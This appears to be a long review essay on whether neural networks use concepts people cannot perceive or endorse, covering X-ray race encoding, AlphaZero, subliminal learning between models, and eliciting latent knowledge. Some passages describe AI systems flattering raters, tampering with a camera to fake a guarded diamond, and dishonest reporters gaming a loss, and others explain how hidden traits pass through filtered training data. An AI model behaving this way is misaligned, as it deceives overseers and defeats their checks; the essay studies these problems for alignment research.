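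Kieval (2026) argues in *Deep Neural Networks, Architectural Constraints, and Scientific Representation* that a general-purpose network can predict a system accurately without representing it scientifically, because nobody has settled what the network's parts stand for. In Kieval's view, building knowledge of the subject into the network's design gives some reason, though not proof, to think that its features follow real structure. AlphaFold's successor is arguably such a case, since its designers built in evolutionary, physical and geometric information. An ordinary image classifier has much less such knowledge built in.

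### Can an explanation be both faithful and meaningful?

Ilyas and colleagues also claim that no explanation can be both meaningful to people and faithful to the model as long as the model relies on brittle features. The severity of this conflict depends on how much the model relies on them. In the two-Gaussian example, the best linear classifier gives the second coordinate 40 times the weight of the first. If people could perceive only the first coordinate, an explanation that mentioned only that coordinate would match the classifier's answer on about 84% of ordinary points, while one that mentioned only the second would match on 98%. If an adversary then moved every point by 0.2, the first explanation would match on only about 24%. An explanation can therefore look fairly faithful on ordinary data and fail under attack.

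People can often understand features they cannot perceive, contrary to another assumption behind the claim. In the artificial problem of Tsipras and colleagues, nobody could see the average of 10,000 noisy inputs, but "the classifier uses the average" is a complete explanation that anyone can follow. The conflict is unavoidable only when a feature has no reasonably short description in terms people already understand.

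Superposition may reduce the conflict further. If an attack works by slightly changing many unrelated concepts at once, a faithful explanation might list 200 familiar concepts, each a little more active than usual. A reader would understand each concept but have difficulty with the length of the list.

Researchers now use several methods to try to describe a network's internal features in words. An early one, network dissection, compares a unit's activity with regions of pictures that people have labelled "dog" or "house". More recent methods often have a language model write the label. The labels can be accurate. When researchers switched off the units labelled "tree" in an image generator, trees disappeared from its pictures.

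Network dissection labels a unit using only its strongest activations, and newer methods usually start from the strongest ones too. Attacks can work through many weak activations, which such labels barely describe. A label can therefore be accurate for ordinary photographs without helping to explain why the network misclassified an altered one.

Sparse autoencoders have a related limitation. Gorton and Lewis used these additional networks to break a classifier's internal states into separate concepts, which people then try to name. Those names don't cover anything the autoencoder fails to reconstruct. Autoencoders reconstruct the internal states of robust classifiers better than those of standard ones, which supports Ilyas and colleagues' view that faithful, readable explanations depend on the model's training. But better reconstruction does not show that people can name the concepts.

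To describe what a model has learned, people also need to have the concept already. Boge discusses SciNet, a network that learned to predict a pendulum's motion. Two of its three internal units tracked the spring constant and the damping constant, but researchers could see this only because they knew which quantities to plot the units against. If a unit tracked something physicists had not yet named, the same plot would show nothing recognisable. Kieval adds that these methods explain what a model does but do not necessarily explain the world it predicts.

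The newer methods weaken the claim without refuting it. They can make some imperceptible features understandable, but in a standard network the readable part of an explanation still leaves out influences that an attacker can use. This omission may not always matter. In *Living with Uncertainty*, Peters (2024) points out that the conclusions of science done entirely by humans are uncertain too, and that demanding full transparency before trusting an AI system's output may be asking too much.

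### Perceiving and endorsing

Debates about human-like features often run together two questions: whether people can perceive a feature, and whether they would endorse its use once someone told them about it. The answers can differ:

| | People would probably endorse it | People would probably reject it |
|---|---|---|
| People can perceive it | Ears, for recognising a cat | A ruler in the picture, for diagnosing a tumour |
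| People cannot perceive it | Colours only birds see, for predicting which mate a bird will choose | Faint sensor noise from a camera that happened to photograph most of the cats |

Adversarial training with a pixel limit discourages a model from using features that a small change could reverse. Those features could include patterns people would be glad to use, and the model can still rely on the ruler, because this training does not address the second question.

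To endorse a predictive feature, people need some idea of where the correlation comes from and when it will fail, which Buckner's tests are meant to find out. They also need to know what the feature will be used for, since an engineer could accept the Gibbs overshoot for timing heartbeats and reject it for measuring voltage.

People may not endorse a model's use of a feature even if they fully understand it. For example, a bank might understand exactly why an applicant's postcode predicts whether a loan will be repaid and still decide that using it would be unfair.

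## Do capable models rely on concepts people neither perceive nor endorse?

A bank can refuse to use postcodes because it knows they are in its data, but people cannot make that choice about a pattern they cannot see. Adversarial examples show classifiers responding to such patterns in pictures that someone has altered. Researchers have since found models responding to imperceptible patterns in unaltered inputs, including X-rays, chess positions and lists of numbers. These cases give a better idea of what capable models depend on in ordinary use.

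### Race in X-rays

Radiologists generally believe that nobody can tell a patient's race from an X-ray. Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained ordinary image networks to do it. Their labels were patients' self-reported race, which they treat as a social category, not a biological one. They measured success by AUC, the probability that a network scores a random patient from a group higher than a random patient outside it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

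The networks scored between 0.91 and 0.99 on X-rays, between 0.87 and 0.96 on chest CT scans, and 0.81 on mammograms. They did almost as well on images from hospitals that had supplied no training data. A later comparison, *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (2025), found that race could be predicted from a chest X-ray model's internal states significantly more accurately than board-certified radiologists could predict it.

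Gichoya and colleagues then tried to find out what the networks were using to identify patients' race. Body-mass index alone gave an AUC of 0.55, and the patient's diagnoses gave at most 0.61. A model that combined age, sex, disease and build reached only 0.65. Dimming the brightest pixels to remove information about bone density left the AUC for Black patients at about 0.96 in one dataset.

Damaging the images did not isolate the pattern either. In *Reading Race*, an earlier version of the study, Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues (2021) filtered out the broad areas of light and dark until their own radiologists could not tell that the pictures were X-rays. Networks trained on these pictures still recognised race well. Networks trained on pictures with the fine detail removed instead also did well until the blurring was obvious. A network that saw only the top-left ninth of each picture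 had an AUC of 0.87, and networks did better than guessing even with pictures of four pixels by four.

This pattern differs from the one that made a network mistake a panda for a gibbon. It is spread across the whole image and survives a lot of random damage, so it may well be a robust feature, although these tests did not use an adversary. If it is robust, training a network to ignore tiny pixel changes would not remove it.

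The source of the information is still disputed. Gichoya and colleagues doubt that hospital routines explain it, because networks also succeeded on images from a single hospital and a single type of equipment. Later work suggests that how staff take the images matters more. Sutariya and Petersen (2026), in *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness*, cite one study in which a count of grey levels was enough to identify race, and another in which the patient's position was a major contributor. *RadDiff* (2026) used a system that describes in words how sets of X-rays differ, and attributed most of the performance to non-biological causes. For heart scans, *An investigation into the causes of race bias* (2025) found that networks relied mainly on regions outside the heart, and that cropping tightly around the heart reduced accuracy almost to chance.

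### Do diagnostic models use it?

A network trained to detect disease can encode patients' race without being trained to recognise it. Banerjee and colleagues trained a network to detect disease, froze it, and trained only a new final layer to predict race from its internal states. The AUC for Black patients was 0.86. This shows that the internal states contained information about race, but not that the information affected the diagnoses.

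In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained 3,456 models on X-rays from one Boston hospital. Models whose internal states contained more information about a patient's demographic group also tended to have larger differences in error rates between groups. For race, the correlation was 0.71 when the task was to detect fluid around the lungs. Yang and colleagues conclude that the models use demographic shortcuts. This is plausible, but the correlation could also arise if some training settings independently increased both the demographic information and the differences in error rates.

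Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, tested reliance more directly. They used six existing image models, four trained on everyday pictures and two on biomedical images. They predicted as much of each model's internal states $X$ as they could from one attribute $a$ of the patient with a linear formula, and subtracted the prediction:

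$$\tilde X = X - \hat X(a)$$

They then trained a diagnostic classifier on $\tilde X$ and measured how much worse it did than one trained on $X$. Race was easy to predict from the original states, with an average AUC of 0.83, but subtracting it lowered the diagnostic AUC by only 0.0015. Heart failure was harder to predict, with an AUC of 0.774, but subtracting it lowered the diagnostic AUC by 0.018, twelve times as much. Doctors might well endorse a model that uses signs of heart failure to detect fluid or an enlarged heart.

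The subtraction removes only what a linear formula can recover. A small neural network could still recover race from the resulting states with an AUC of 0.91. When Kim and colleagues repeated the test with a non-linear method on five attributes, race and sex again mattered least, though they still had some effect. The diagnostic classifiers were also simple and were fitted to frozen models, so a fully trained diagnostic network might use race more.

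A model can make more errors for one group than another even if it is equally good at distinguishing X-rays with and without a finding in both groups. *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues, 2026) compared the performance of 117 chest X-ray models across race groups within each of two hospitals. None of the models had a significant race difference in AUC. But when all patients had the same threshold for reporting a finding, 107 of the models had significantly different false alarm rates between race groups at one hospital, with a median difference of 12 per 100 X-rays without the finding. At the other hospital, 54 models had a significant difference, with a median of 6.

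One group's scores were therefore higher overall, although the models ranked patients within each group about equally well. Lotfinia and colleagues found the same pattern with features from an untrained network with random parameters, so the pattern probably does not depend on a concept of race learned in pretraining. The random features could still carry information about race, and the study did not trace where the shift in scores came from.

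Kim and colleagues report AUC differences between race groups, averaging 0.069, which seems to conflict with this. However, they compare the best and worst of four groups, and Lotfinia and colleagues point out that this difference is above zero even when a model performs equally well on every group, because each group's AUC is estimated from a limited number of patients. Removing race from the internal states also did not narrow the gap.

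The amount of race information in a diagnostic model also depends on its data. Sutariya and Petersen used only frontal X-rays, kept one per patient and tested on equal numbers from each group. Race was then much harder to predict from their diagnostic network, with an AUC of 0.64. Cropping the X-rays to the lungs lowered the AUC for race on another hospital's images from 0.623 to 0.593 and barely affected diagnosis.

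So networks clearly detect something in these images that people do not, but the most direct evidence suggests that diagnosis depends on it only slightly. Even a slight dependence would be hard to supervise. Gichoya and colleagues worry that if a model misdiagnosed patients because it used race, a radiologist looking at the same image would have no way to notice.

### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

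In chess, the unfamiliar patterns are clearly useful. AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned by playing against itself, without studying human games, and became stronger than any person. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) asked whether AlphaZero had concepts that people lack and whether people could learn them.

They define a concept as a unit of knowledge that someone can pass on to help another player solve a task. Inside the network, they represent concept $c$ at layer $l$ as a direction $v_{c,l}$ and look for the simplest one that fits:

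$$\min \|v_{c,l}\|_1 \quad \text{such that the concept constraints hold}$$

The constraints make the direction separate positions, or sequences of positions, where the concept applies from those where it does not. Minimising the norm $\|\cdot\|_1$, which is the sum of the absolute values of the direction's entries, leaves most of them at zero. As a check, the researchers found directions for known chess themes and pushed the internal state of AlphaZero's network along them. The network then solved more puzzles on those themes.

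To find new concepts, they kept only directions with information present in the network's internal states for AlphaZero's games but not for human games. They also required that another AI system could learn the concept from examples. Four grandmasters, three of them rated above 2700, then solved puzzles based on the remaining concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and tried new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. The reported percentages correspond to these counts:

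| Grandmaster | Before studying the solutions | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 16 |

In one puzzle, a grandmaster developed a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero instead moved the bishop further forward first, so that Black would chase it away with a pawn, and then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The advanced pawn weakened the defence of Black's king enough for a queen sacrifice to work several moves later. The grandmaster called the idea clever after seeing it. On other puzzles based on this concept, the grandmaster's score rose from none of four to two of four.

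Together, the grandmasters improved from 13 to 24 correct answers out of 52. This is encouraging, but no comparison group practised without AlphaZero's solutions, and the later puzzles may have been easier. The players may also have learned AlphaZero's general style rather than the particular concepts. At least one concept did not transfer, since a grandmaster who had initially found the right move for it chose a different move from AlphaZero's in the final test.

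The study shows that people can probably learn some of a superhuman system's unfamiliar concepts. It cannot show what share they can learn, because Schut and colleagues discarded any concept that another AI system could not pick up from examples, and their method finds only concepts that correspond to a single direction.

### Preferences hidden in numbers

Alex Cloud and colleagues found a stranger case in 2025, which they called subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the usual procedure:

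1. Instruct a language model, the "teacher", to love cats.
2. Have it continue lists of random three-digit numbers.
3. Delete every reply that contains anything but numbers and separators.
4. Train a second model, the "student", on about 10,000 of the remaining replies, without the instruction about cats.
5. Ask the student for its favourite animal.

The student often names cats much more frequently than it did before. A person who read the training data would find only numbers.

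A simplified version of Cloud and colleagues' theory shows why this can happen when both models start from the same parameters. Suppose the teacher differs from the starting model by a small change $\delta$ in its parameters, and let the matrix $J$ record how much each output changes with each parameter. The teacher's outputs then differ from the starting model's by about $J\delta$. If the student trains to reduce the squared difference from the teacher's outputs, its first step is proportional to $J^\top J\delta$. The overlap between this step and the teacher's change is

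$$\delta^\top J^\top J\,\delta = \|J\delta\|^2 \ge 0$$

The student therefore cannot move away from the teacher on this step, and it moves towards the teacher if their outputs differ, whatever those outputs are about. A model with different parameters has a different matrix, so copying the same numbers won't necessarily move it towards the teacher's preference.

In the usual experiment, the teacher has an extra instruction and not altered parameters. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, found that the instruction works much like adding a fixed vector to the model's internal state. They estimated the vector by averaging the difference the instruction makes:

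$$v_{\text{teacher}} = \mathbb{E}_x\big[h(\text{trait instruction}, x) - h(\text{neutral instruction}, x)\big]$$

where $h$ is the internal state on prompt $x$. Training on the numbers gave the student a closely aligned vector. When Blank and colleagues removed the vector from the teacher while it wrote the numbers, students picked up almost none of the preference.

Adding a model's own vector also helped it predict the numbers it had written under the instruction. This fits the argument about standard training, because the preference improves prediction, which the loss rewards. The vectors helped less reliably across models, and those from a model called OLMo worsened predictions of another model's numbers.

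### How specific is the signal?

Cloud and colleagues found no transfer between models with different starting parameters, which suggested that a shared start might be necessary. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, tested this with two families of small research models, Pythia and OLMo. They counted how often a student named the target animal with a higher probability than every control student, and by how much its probability exceeded that of its matched control in those runs:

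| Teacher and student | Runs above every control | Median gain in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Pythia, different start and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Same OLMo model | 86% | 9.6 points |
| OLMo, different start and training data | 37% | 2.5 points |
| One Pythia, one OLMo | 14% | 2.5 points |

Transfer between different models occurs, but it is usually much weaker. Part of the signal was just how often the teacher used each number. When Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's sequences with random numbers that matched only those frequencies, 40% to 92% of the effect remained in Pythia, but only 5% to 36% in OLMo.

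In another common training method, the student writes ordinary text and trains to match the probabilities the teacher gives to each possible next word. With this method, same-model pairs no longer showed consistently stronger transfer than cross-model pairs. This transfer is easier to explain than transfer through numbers, because the probabilities can include those for animal names, and leaving those names out of the calculation sharply reduced the transfer.

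The effect can also be fragile. Nief and colleagues trained a student model under an opening instruction that called it ChatGPT. The student named wolves, the target animal, in 97.9% of answers under the same instruction, but in only 13.0% with no instruction. The effect also disappeared when they trained all of the model's parameters instead of a small add-on known as LoRA. Tang and colleagues did find transfer with all parameters trained, in a much smaller model, so the effect doesn't require the add-on.

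Other follow-ups suggest that the student acquires an inexact copy of the teacher's preference. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) examined preferences for 30 animals, 30 colours and 30 cities, and found that similar preferences also rose, sometimes by more than the one the teacher held. *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that students can also acquire preferences among pictures of animals.

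People can't see the preference in the numbers, and presumably wouldn't endorse it as something a student model should learn from them. But the pattern mostly reflects the teacher model and contains no information about cats. It is more like the adversarial bugs that fool one network but not a freshly trained one than like a useful feature of photographs. It would still matter to a company that trains new models on old models' outputs, because deleting every visible mention of a trait may not stop the new models from picking it up.

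### The case for convergence

These cases do not settle whether more capable models will rely more or less on unfamiliar concepts. John Wentworth has proposed a reason for optimism, the natural abstraction hypothesis, which holds that many kinds of learner will arrive at roughly the same high-level concepts as people because the world makes some summaries useful. He set out to test it in a 2021 post, *Testing the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*.

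For example, a cat's ears, gait and skeleton each reveal that it is a cat, so "cat" summarises information that appears in many places. A learner can infer almost nothing else from the exact position of one hair. *Natural Abstractions*, a critical review of the agenda, calls this account the redundant information hypothesis and distinguishes it from the general hypothesis.

Wentworth and David Lorell later made the idea more precise with "natural latents". Suppose $X_1,\dots,X_n$ are parts of a system and $\Lambda$ is a summary of them. The summary is a natural latent if the parts are independent once $\Lambda$ is known and someone could still work out $\Lambda$ after losing any one part. They prove that, under suitable conditions, if two learners make the same predictions about the observations and one has a natural latent, the other can translate it into its own terms. The result does not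 cover a learner that predicts better than people do, which is the case that matters most for superhuman systems.

The hypothesis also has to explain why people use different concepts. A comment on Wentworth's post points out that languages, cultures and academic fields divide up the world differently, even though human brains are nearly alike. *Abstractions are not Natural* also argues against the hypothesis. Learners with different goals might need different summaries of the same world, just as a surgeon and a portrait painter attend to different features of a face.

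A related proposal has had more empirical testing. In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues argued that as models improve, their internal descriptions of data become more alike, even across text and images, and approach a shared statistical model of reality. They called this the Platonic representation hypothesis. One common test takes each of $n$ items, finds its $k$ nearest neighbours according to model $A$ and according to model $B$, and measures the overlap:

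$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|N_A(i)\cap N_B(i)|}{k}$$

With 1,000 items and ten neighbours each, two unrelated models would share about 1% of neighbours. Huh and colleagues found that this overlap tends to rise as models become more capable.

In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) showed that larger networks can get higher similarity scores without being more alike. To correct for this, they shuffled the items so that the two models' descriptions no longer matched, and measured how far the real score exceeded the shuffled ones. After this correction, the rise in similarity with network size largely disappeared in measures that compare whole sets of descriptions. Agreement remained about which items are neighbours, but not about how far apart those neighbours are.

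Even that correction may have removed too much. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, show that the disappearance can result from correcting the highest score across a network's layers, so they regard global convergence as an open question. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming but finds no consensus on what the models converge to. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that some of the agreement between models may reflect spurious correlations.

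The models in these tests may agree with each other because they learned mostly from photographs that people took and text that people wrote, data that share a human point of view. Agreement between models doesn't show that they agree with people. According to *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026), the tests have mainly covered static pictures and text, with little work on models that predict the results of actions.

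### The case for divergence

Chris Olah, who helped found the field of interpretability, has conjectured that convergence with human concepts is only one stage as models improve. In his account, very simple models are easy to understand, while somewhat better ones have muddled features because they lack the capacity to represent the right ones cleanly. Features become clearer as models approach human ability, then increasingly alien as models surpass it, because the best concepts for the task are no longer ones that people have.

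The conjecture and the convergence hypotheses both predict that models will have more recognisable features as they improve, up to roughly human ability. The preference for shape in models trained on very large datasets fits this. The predictions differ for models beyond human ability. Testing them there would require a series of models, from weak to superhuman on one task, with people trying to understand a random sample of features from each. The chess study covers a single superhuman system and a selected sample, so it cannot show whether the system's concepts are more alien than those of a weaker program.

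Other evidence suggests that networks and people can reach similar judgements using different features. Florian Mahner and colleagues (2025) compared people's choices in an odd-one-out task with those derived from an image network, and extracted the dimensions that best explained each. People's choices depended mostly on meaning, such as whether something was an animal or a tool, while the network's depended more on visual properties. Many of the network's dimensions looked easy to interpret at first, but closer comparison showed that they differed substantially from the human ones. A high overlap between nearest neighbours could hide this sort of disagreement, since two cats can be neighbours because they are both animals or because they are both furry.

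### Perception, language and superhuman skill

The strongest evidence that models rely on features people can't perceive comes from perception tasks. Image networks use such features to classify ordinary pictures, and a model can agree with other models about which photographs are similar yet match noise to "bedroom", as CLIP did in Salvatore and colleagues' study. The convergence hypotheses have passed some of their tests in perception, but those tests use natural photographs and would not detect disagreement about altered ones. Whether people would endorse the features depends heavily on the task. The X-ray studies raise more concern about features networks could use than about those they have been shown to use.

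We have more reason to expect language models to share human concepts, because they learn from human writing. In subliminal learning, the preference that a teacher model passes to a student is for something familiar, such as cats, and only the means of transmission is unfamiliar. Blank and colleagues also added random vectors to a teacher, and students learned to imitate them even though the vectors had no recognisable meaning and produced no visible trait. This shows that a language model can acquire an internal direction with no human counterpart, but not that such directions guide important decisions. Most of the experiments used small models and simple preferences, so they are weak evidence about the largest models.

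The evidence on superhuman skill is mixed. Schut and colleagues cite earlier work that found many human chess concepts inside AlphaZero. This is better evidence for convergence than agreement among image models, since AlphaZero never saw a human game and cannot have copied the concepts from one. Yet the grandmasters also described some of its ideas as "not natural", as Olah's conjecture would predict. AlphaZero could use familiar concepts for much of its play and owe some of its advantage to unfamiliar ones.

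Chess also makes unfamiliar concepts unusually easy to endorse. A grandmaster who doubts a strange move can follow the line to its end and see whether it wins. If a medical model recommended a treatment for reasons no doctor recognised, the outcome might take years to appear, and doctors would have to decide whether to trust the concept before then.

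## What follows for specifying what an AI system should do?

Doctors who cannot check a medical model's concepts can still ask whether its objective matches theirs. People mostly specify that objective the way they specify an image class, with examples and scores. Engineers train a language model on examples of good answers, or they adjust its parameters to raise the ratings that people or other models give its answers.

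The four-step argument also applies here if some patterns in an answer get high ratings without being what people meant to reward. Agreeing with the user is one such pattern. It often pleases the rater, so training that rewards only ratings does not favour accuracy over agreement when both are rated equally. Two theoretical arguments suggest that this ambiguity is harder to remove from behaviour than from pictures.

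### Inferring what someone wants from what they do

In inverse reinforcement learning, an AI assistant tries to work out what a person wants by watching what they do. This is difficult because people make mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person with two unknowns, a reward function and a planner. The reward function $R$ represents what the person wants by giving a number to each action in each situation. The planner $p$ turns a reward function into a policy $\pi$, a list of what the person does in every situation. The planner contains all the person's skill, bias and weakness of will. A pair $(p, R)$ fits the person's behavior if $p(R)=\pi$.

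Someone who takes cake over fruit every afternoon fits at least four descriptions:

| What the person wants | How the person chooses |
|---|---|
| Cake | Takes the best option available now |
| Nothing | Acts this way whatever the goal |
| To avoid cake | Takes the worst option available now |
| Good health | Plans fairly well but gives in to temptation |

An assistant that believed the first description would bring more cake, and one that believed the fourth might suggest fruit. Watching the person for longer would not help, because Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the assistant already knows the person's whole policy and can predict them perfectly. Any reward function fits any policy, since a planner can ignore the reward function and produce the policy anyway. They also apply an earlier theorem, which implies that whatever the assistant does, its loss under some reward function is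 at least half the largest possible loss.

The usual answer to a result like this is to prefer simple explanations, as Goldblum and colleagues did for ordinary datasets. Armstrong and Mindermann show that simplicity fails here. They measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest program that outputs it, and the proof has three steps:

1. Every pair that fits contains the policy, because running the planner on the reward function produces it. No pair can therefore be much simpler than the policy itself.
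2. A few extra lines of code turn the policy into each of the first three descriptions in the table. For the first, let $R_\pi$ give 1 to whatever the person does and 0 to everything else, and let the planner pick the action with the highest immediate reward. For the second, the planner outputs $\pi$ and ignores a reward function that is always zero. For the third, flip the sign of $R_\pi$ and let the planner pick the lowest reward.
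3. These three descriptions are therefore about as simple as any description that fits.

The fourth description has a mirror image. Define the planner $-p$ by $(-p)(R)=p(-R)$. Then

$$(-p)(-R)=p(R)=\pi$$

A person who wants good health would behave identically to a person who wants the exact opposite and plans in the opposite way. These two descriptions are almost equally simple, so an assistant cannot use simplicity to decide which is right.

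The proof needs a programming language that can express these operations briefly, because anyone could invent a language in which the sensible description is a single symbol. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, without proving it, that the sensible description is more complex than the silly ones because it has to state the size of every human bias. For example, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers can affect how much they will pay for things, and the effect is apparently larger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about which choices are irrational, and sometimes change their minds when someone argues with them.

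This ambiguity is worse than the one in the two-Gaussian model, where points from wider clouds would have supplied the missing preference. Here the assistant already has all of the person's behaviour, so more data wouldn't help. If the person says "I wish I ate less cake", that is behaviour too, and someone has to assume that the person means it. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative and point out that people must share many of them, because people often agree about what others want and where they go wrong.

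Learning a planner and a reward function together from behaviour is impossible without assumptions, but the necessary assumptions may be fairly modest. In a 2020 interview on the podcast AXRP, Rohin Shah described training a neural network to learn both from simulated behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a similar attempt, which starts from a planner with only random errors and then adapts it to systematic ones, and they call it promising.

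All the descriptions predict the same actions, so the theorem isn't a problem for a system that only imitates people. But the descriptions have different implications for a system that tries to do better than the person, which is what people usually want from a capable assistant.

### Two reporters that give the same answers

Asking a system what it knows runs into a similar problem. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. Its predictor takes a proposed series of actions and predicts what the vault's camera will show. The system searches for actions whose predicted video looks good to people, but some of those actions might replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera.

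The predictor's internal state must reflect the tampering, or it could not predict the video correctly. Engineers could therefore add a "reporter" that reads the internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" They would train it on simple cases, where people are sure of the answer, and hope it also answers truthfully in complicated ones.

Let $z$ be the predictor's internal state, $v(z)$ the video it predicts, and $q$ a question. Two very different reporters are possible:

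$$\text{direct translator: } T(z,q) \qquad\qquad \text{human simulator: } H(v(z),q)$$

The direct translator, $T$, converts the predictor's information into human terms. If the predictor records what is at each point in the vault, $T$ searches those points for the diamond. The human simulator, $H$, predicts what a person would conclude from watching the video. (Both can also use the list of actions, which the formulas leave out.) In the simple cases the person is right, so $T$ and $H$ give the same answers and have the same training loss. When a plan fools the camera, only $T$ reports that it did.

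If the people who label the training cases make mistakes, the human simulator and the direct translator no longer tie. The simulator gets the lower loss because it reproduces the mistakes, so training favours the wrong one. The same distinction between tied and favoured cases applies to image classifiers.

Searching for good plans makes the problem worse because it works much like an adversarial attack. The vault's search looks for actions that raise the score for "looks safe", just as an attack looks for pixel changes that raise the score for "gibbon". A scoring function can be right about nearly every ordinary plan and still be badly wrong about the plan that scores highest.

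Christiano and colleagues think extra cameras are worthwhile but do not want to depend on them, since a more capable system could find plans that fool those too. Others proposed changes to the loss. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes one that rewards reporters whose answers vary more with the predictor's state, because the human simulator ignores most of that state. A dishonest reporter can also earn this reward by using the state as a source of random numbers. It can use them to choose which of the situations consistent with the video to describe, so its answers vary a great deal without being more truthful.

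These are worst-case arguments. Christiano and colleagues reject a training method if they can imagine a plausible case where it fails, and they say it is not obvious which reporter ordinary training would find. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) reviews some encouraging evidence. A language model's internal states can help predict whether a statement is true even when the text the model writes is misleading. Strong models that learn from a weaker model's labels also correct some of the weaker model's errors, but they copy others, and Harris and colleagues expect systematic errors to be the ones that persist.

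### Letting people decide how to generalise

In 2020 Paul Christiano proposed "learning the prior", which uses human judgement to decide between rules that fit the same data. *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)* explains a simplified version with photographs of dogs. Every husky in the labelled set is standing on snow, but some in the new, unlabelled set are on grass. A network might learn to label any picture with white pixels in the bottom half as a husky. People who know dogs but have never heard of huskies would think this an unlikely way to define a breed.

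The method searches for written instructions $z$ that people find plausible and that explain the labels:

1. People judge how plausible different instructions are, and a model learns to predict their judgements.
2. People judge how likely each label is for a photograph if the instructions are correct, and a model learns to predict those judgements too.
3. A program searches for the instructions that maximise

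$$\log P_H(z)+\sum_{(x,y)\in D}\log P_H(y\mid x,z)$$

where $P_H$ is the probability a person would give.

4. People use the winning instructions to label a sample of the new photographs, and a final model learns from those labels.

The final model learns from the kind of photographs it will have to classify, so its own bias no longer determines how it classifies huskies on grass.

The formula settles ties as people would, but a rule they find implausible can still win if it fits the data slightly better. Suppose people find "a large, fluffy dog that looks like a wolf" 1,000 times as plausible as the snow rule. This gives the sensible description a lead of 6.9 in the first term, so it wins if both rules fit the photographs equally well. But suppose there are 1,000 photographs, and the snow rule gives each correct label a probability of 0.99 while the sensible description gives it 0.98. The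 snow rule then gains 10.2 in the second term and wins overall. For the sensible description to win, people would need a stronger prior or photographs taken in other places.

The post calls the method more of a research proposal than an algorithm because the practical obstacles are large. Searching through texts is less efficient than adjusting a network's parameters. To compete with an ordinary network, the instructions would have to contain roughly as much information as the network does, and some of that information is hard to put into words. A blind person labelling dogs from written instructions would have to work through the picture pixel by pixel.

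Alternatively, $z$ could be a network with notes attached, such as "neuron 327 indicates dog ears". People could then reject a network in which a snow detector alone sets off the husky detector. This works only if the notes are accurate, so it depends on methods for describing internal features, which tend to miss weak activations.

Learning the prior would not remove adversarial examples either. The final model is still a network trained on a sample of people's labels, and tiny pixel changes could fool it as they fool any other network. Human plausibility is also a poor guide where a model knows more than people do. Grandmasters called some of AlphaZero's ideas "not natural", and a method that scored chess advice by how natural it seemed would have marked those ideas down. Christiano's full proposal tries to go beyond unaided human judgement by having AI systems help people assess very long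 instructions, for example through debate.

### Adversarial training for values

Adversarial training is the most successful way of making image classifiers robust, so people have asked whether a similar method could make a system's learned model of human values robust. Zack Davis's essay *Ironing Out the Squiggles* (2024) revisits a 2018 disagreement between Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano. Yudkowsky expected gradient descent to leave "weird squiggles" in whatever it learned, meaning inputs that look typical but get the wrong answer, and he did not think any realistic amount of computing power would remove them. Christiano thought it more likely that classifying every altered picture correctly just takes a bigger network and more data than classifying most of them correctly.

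Davis found evidence for both views. In an experiment by Justin Gilmer and colleagues, a network learned to tell apart points on two spheres with the same centre, one of radius 1 and the other of radius 1.3, in a high-dimensional space. After training on a million examples, it made no mistakes on 10 million new points. Yet most axes of its decision boundary were the wrong length, so it would misclassify some points on the spheres. As evidence for the other view, attacks on an adversarially trained digit classifier made changes that people can recognise, such as deleting part of the loop of a 9 to make a 7. Davis tentatively concluded that the squiggles may be removable.

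Results on images since then suggest that both men were partly right. Robust accuracy rises with model size and data, as Christiano expected, but Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that it rises far too slowly to match people with any realistic amount of computing. Yudkowsky predicted that nobody would have a competitive method free of squiggles by the time people were trying to build human-level AI, and for images that has held so far.

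In a comment on Davis's essay, Wei Dai raised a problem that more computing power would not solve. Adversarial training needs a list of the attacks to defend against and the correct label for every attacked input. In the case that worried Davis, the attacker's role is played by a very capable system searching for actions that score well, and nobody can list in advance what it might try. Even for pictures, a learner that does not know which changes an attacker can make needs an oracle, meaning an outside source that reveals its failures.

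Choosing the labels is no easier. People assume that a picture of a panda still shows a panda after any small change. But similar actions can have very different consequences. Changing one digit of an account number, for example, can send the money to a stranger. Another commenter noted that a tiny change to a business plan can decide whether the business survives. Dai considered asking people to label each new situation instead, but thought this would be slow. It might also be unsafe, because people's own judgements of value may have adversarial examples. Dai suggested working out how people resolve philosophical questions and using that to extend their values to new situations, but this is far from a training method.

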